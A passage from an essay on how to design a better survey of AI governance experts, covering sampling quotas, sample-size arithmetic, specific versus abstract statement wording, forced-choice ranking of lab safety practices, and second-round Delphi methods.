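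The 2024 paper shows how those numbers help readers see which views are likely to be missing. People in industry made up 17.2% of the invitees but 7.9% of the respondents, so about six of the 52 replied, compared with more than a quarter of academics and nonprofit staff.

Next, the researchers would set quotas for lab employees, academics, officials and civil society staff, and keep inviting people until the quotas are filled. They should also set quotas for disciplines such as computer science, law and safety engineering, and cap the number of respondents from any one company. This would stop a single lab or school of thought from dominating the results.

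Quotas don't make the sample representative, because the people who agree to fill a place may still be those keenest to take part. Quotas also put anonymity at risk. Four sectors and five disciplines make 20 combinations, so a survey of 270 people would have an average of 13 or 14 in each. Some combinations would have only one or two people, so the researchers should publish results by sector and by discipline but never by both together.

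### How many people it takes

The size of the sample depends on what the researchers want to compare. Suppose that 80% of lab employees and 65% of academics would agree with a statement. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.80 − 0.65)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. Their sum, squared, is 7.84. The 0.3875 measures how much individual answers vary within the two groups, and 0.0225 is the squared gap between the groups. The result is 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135 people in each group.

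A single comparison would therefore need 270 respondents, nearly three times the 92 people on the 2023 list. Researchers would have to invite about 490 people at the 2023 response rate, or about 1,080 at the rate Uuk and colleagues achieved. Of the studies above, only the Delphi panel was large enough, and it would have had to split evenly into two groups.

The 2023 survey compared about 23 lab respondents with about 23 people from academia and civil society. With groups that small, a gap would have to be about as wide as 80% against 43% to have an 80% chance of being detected at p < 0.05. The strictest threshold Schuett and colleagues used when testing all fifty statements was p < 0.001. At that threshold, a survey would need about 294 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 65%.

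There may not be that many specialists in AI governance at the labs. The formula assumes that respondents are a small random sample of a large group. If only 100 people qualified and 80 answered, the researchers could describe what those 80 thought, and the 20 missing answers would be the main source of doubt. In a small field, it makes sense to choose a few comparisons in advance and try to reach almost everyone.

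### Wording the statements

Each statement should include a trigger, a deadline and a cost, so that respondents all rate the same thing. Similarly, several participants in the 2024 study told Uuk and colleagues that their answers would have been more precise if they had been given scenarios matching measures with specific threats, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen.

For pausing development, the versions might look like this:

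| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract, close to 2023 | AGI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. |
| Specific | If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network without human help, the lab should stop training it within 24 hours and wait for an outside review, even if this delays the next release by three months. |
| Specific, reversed | If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network without human help, the lab should be free to continue training it during an outside review, to avoid delaying the next release by three months. |

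The specific version fixes the vagueness, but it takes longer to read and gives respondents more to dislike. If each statement took 45 seconds, twenty would take 15 minutes, longer than most people spent on the entire 2023 questionnaire. The new survey would therefore have to cover far fewer practices. The researchers would also have to work out the triggers with specialists first, or respondents would spend their time objecting to them.

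Showing half the respondents the specific version of a statement and the other half a reversed version would expose acquiescence bias. If 80% agree that the lab should stop and 40% agree that it should be free to continue, at least 20% of the answers conflict, and some respondents are probably agreeing out of habit. The survey would be no longer, because each person would still see one statement. Hurried respondents might misread the reversed version, but wording it without "not" reduces that risk.

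Another option is to ask how effective a measure would be instead of whether respondents agree with it. Uuk and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 15 people at a conference, and no measure got the top answer, "extremely effective", from a majority. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests such a scale would also reduce the ceiling effect. They returned to an agree-disagree scale for the main survey.

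The researchers should also randomly assign respondents to see either the abstract or the specific wording, to show how much of the 2023 consensus depended on vagueness. If 92% support a pause when the wording is abstract and 60% when it is specific, the difference comes from the added details or from chance, because random assignment makes the two groups otherwise alike on average. This holds even if the researchers chose the respondents by hand, though the size of the effect might differ among other experts.

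Detecting a drop from 80% to 65% takes about 135 people per version, so comparing an abstract statement with two specific ones, one taking a month and the other six months, would need about 405. Showing everyone all three versions would take fewer people, but respondents would notice what had changed and might try to look consistent.

### Making respondents choose

Forcing respondents to choose between practices would show which ones they would give up last, and that is closer to the decision a company with a limited budget has to make.

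The exercise in which experts chose ten measures out of 27 was a step in this direction. Almost two-thirds of them chose third-party model audits. Uuk and colleagues recommend eight measures partly because more than 40% of respondents chose each of them. But if everyone had picked at random, about 37% would have chosen each measure. With 76 respondents, chance could easily produce a result just over 40%, but not one as high as the result for audits.

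A shorter list of choices separates practices better. Take the five practices in the abstract of the 2023 paper, all with 98% agreement, and suppose that the same 51 people had to say which two a lab should fund first. The choices below are invented:

| Practice | Agreement share in 2023 | Times chosen | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 98% | 36 | 71% |
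| Third-party model audits | 98% | 28 | 55% |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98% | 20 | 39% |
| Red teaming | 98% | 11 | 22% |
| Safety restrictions | 98% | 7 | 14% |

If respondents picked at random, each practice would get about 40%. In this example, evaluations are clearly ahead of safety restrictions, although their ratings were indistinguishable.

The gap between first and second place is less certain. Suppose 20 people chose both evaluations and audits. Then 16 chose evaluations but not audits, and 8 chose audits but not evaluations. If those 24 people had each tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would come up about 15% of the time. So even a forced choice by 51 people gives only a rough order.

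Forced choice, in which respondents pick two practices out of five, has drawbacks. A practice that comes last may still be essential, so the survey should keep the ordinary ratings too. Respondents may also skip red teaming because they expect an audit to include it, so the practices should be defined to overlap as little as possible. The survey should offer "none of these" for people who think all five are useless. Choosing two out of five takes less than a minute, but comparing thirty practices would mean showing each person several small random sets, which adds a few minutes and is tedious.

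### Reasons and a second round

A comment box where respondents could explain their ratings would show why they disagree, which the 2023 ratings couldn't. The 76 experts in the 2024 study wrote roughly 120 pages of comments. On audits, for example, they worried about the lack of standard test methods and about whether auditors would be independent and competent, which are problems a standards body can work on.

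A better survey would ask all respondents to explain their answers to the same three or four statements, whether they agreed or disagreed. If it asked for reasons only when someone disagreed, respondents would soon notice that agreeing is quicker.

Written reasons are also the biggest threat to anonymity, because a specialist's colleagues may recognise an argument or a turn of phrase. The researchers could publish summaries instead, but readers would then depend on the quality of the summaries. Uuk and colleagues published summaries, using an AI model to help find patterns and having people check the results. For the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues had three analysts review the comments and kept those that at least two considered relevant to a theme.

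All these additions would make the survey longer, and people drop out of long surveys. About 160 people answered each of the first statements in the thresholds survey, but only about 113 answered each of the last ones. In the 2024 study, 29 people started but didn't finish, and the researchers discarded their answers. A new survey could limit the effect of dropout by showing the statements in random order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

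Finally, the survey would include a second round a few weeks later, in which respondents would see the first results and a selection of reasons, then rate the disputed statements again. Saeri and colleagues argue that repeated rounds reduce disagreement that comes only from misunderstood definitions. In 2023 this could have helped with enterprise risk management, which a quarter of respondents felt unable to judge. With an explanation, they might have supported or opposed it, which would have been more informative than "I don't know".

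Respondents may move towards the majority in the second round just because they have seen the first round's results. Anonymity removes the pressure to please a famous colleague, but someone who learns that 90% of experts disagree with them may still change their answer without being persuaded. The researchers could test for this by showing half the respondents the reasons and the percentages, and the other half only the reasons. They should also publish the results of both rounds.

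A second round needs a way to match each person's answers to those they gave in the first. The 2023 survey avoided such matching by keeping names separate from opinions. An outside party could hold the list that links people to random codes and delete it after the second round. Some people will drop out between rounds. If 80% return, the researchers need about 340 respondents in the first round to have 270 in the second.

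Repeating the same questions after a year or two would also measure how opinion changes. This would require keeping the 2023 wording of at least some statements, even where it is flawed. The researchers should invite as many of the original 92 people as they can and report their answers separately, since otherwise a change in the results could just reflect a change in who was asked.
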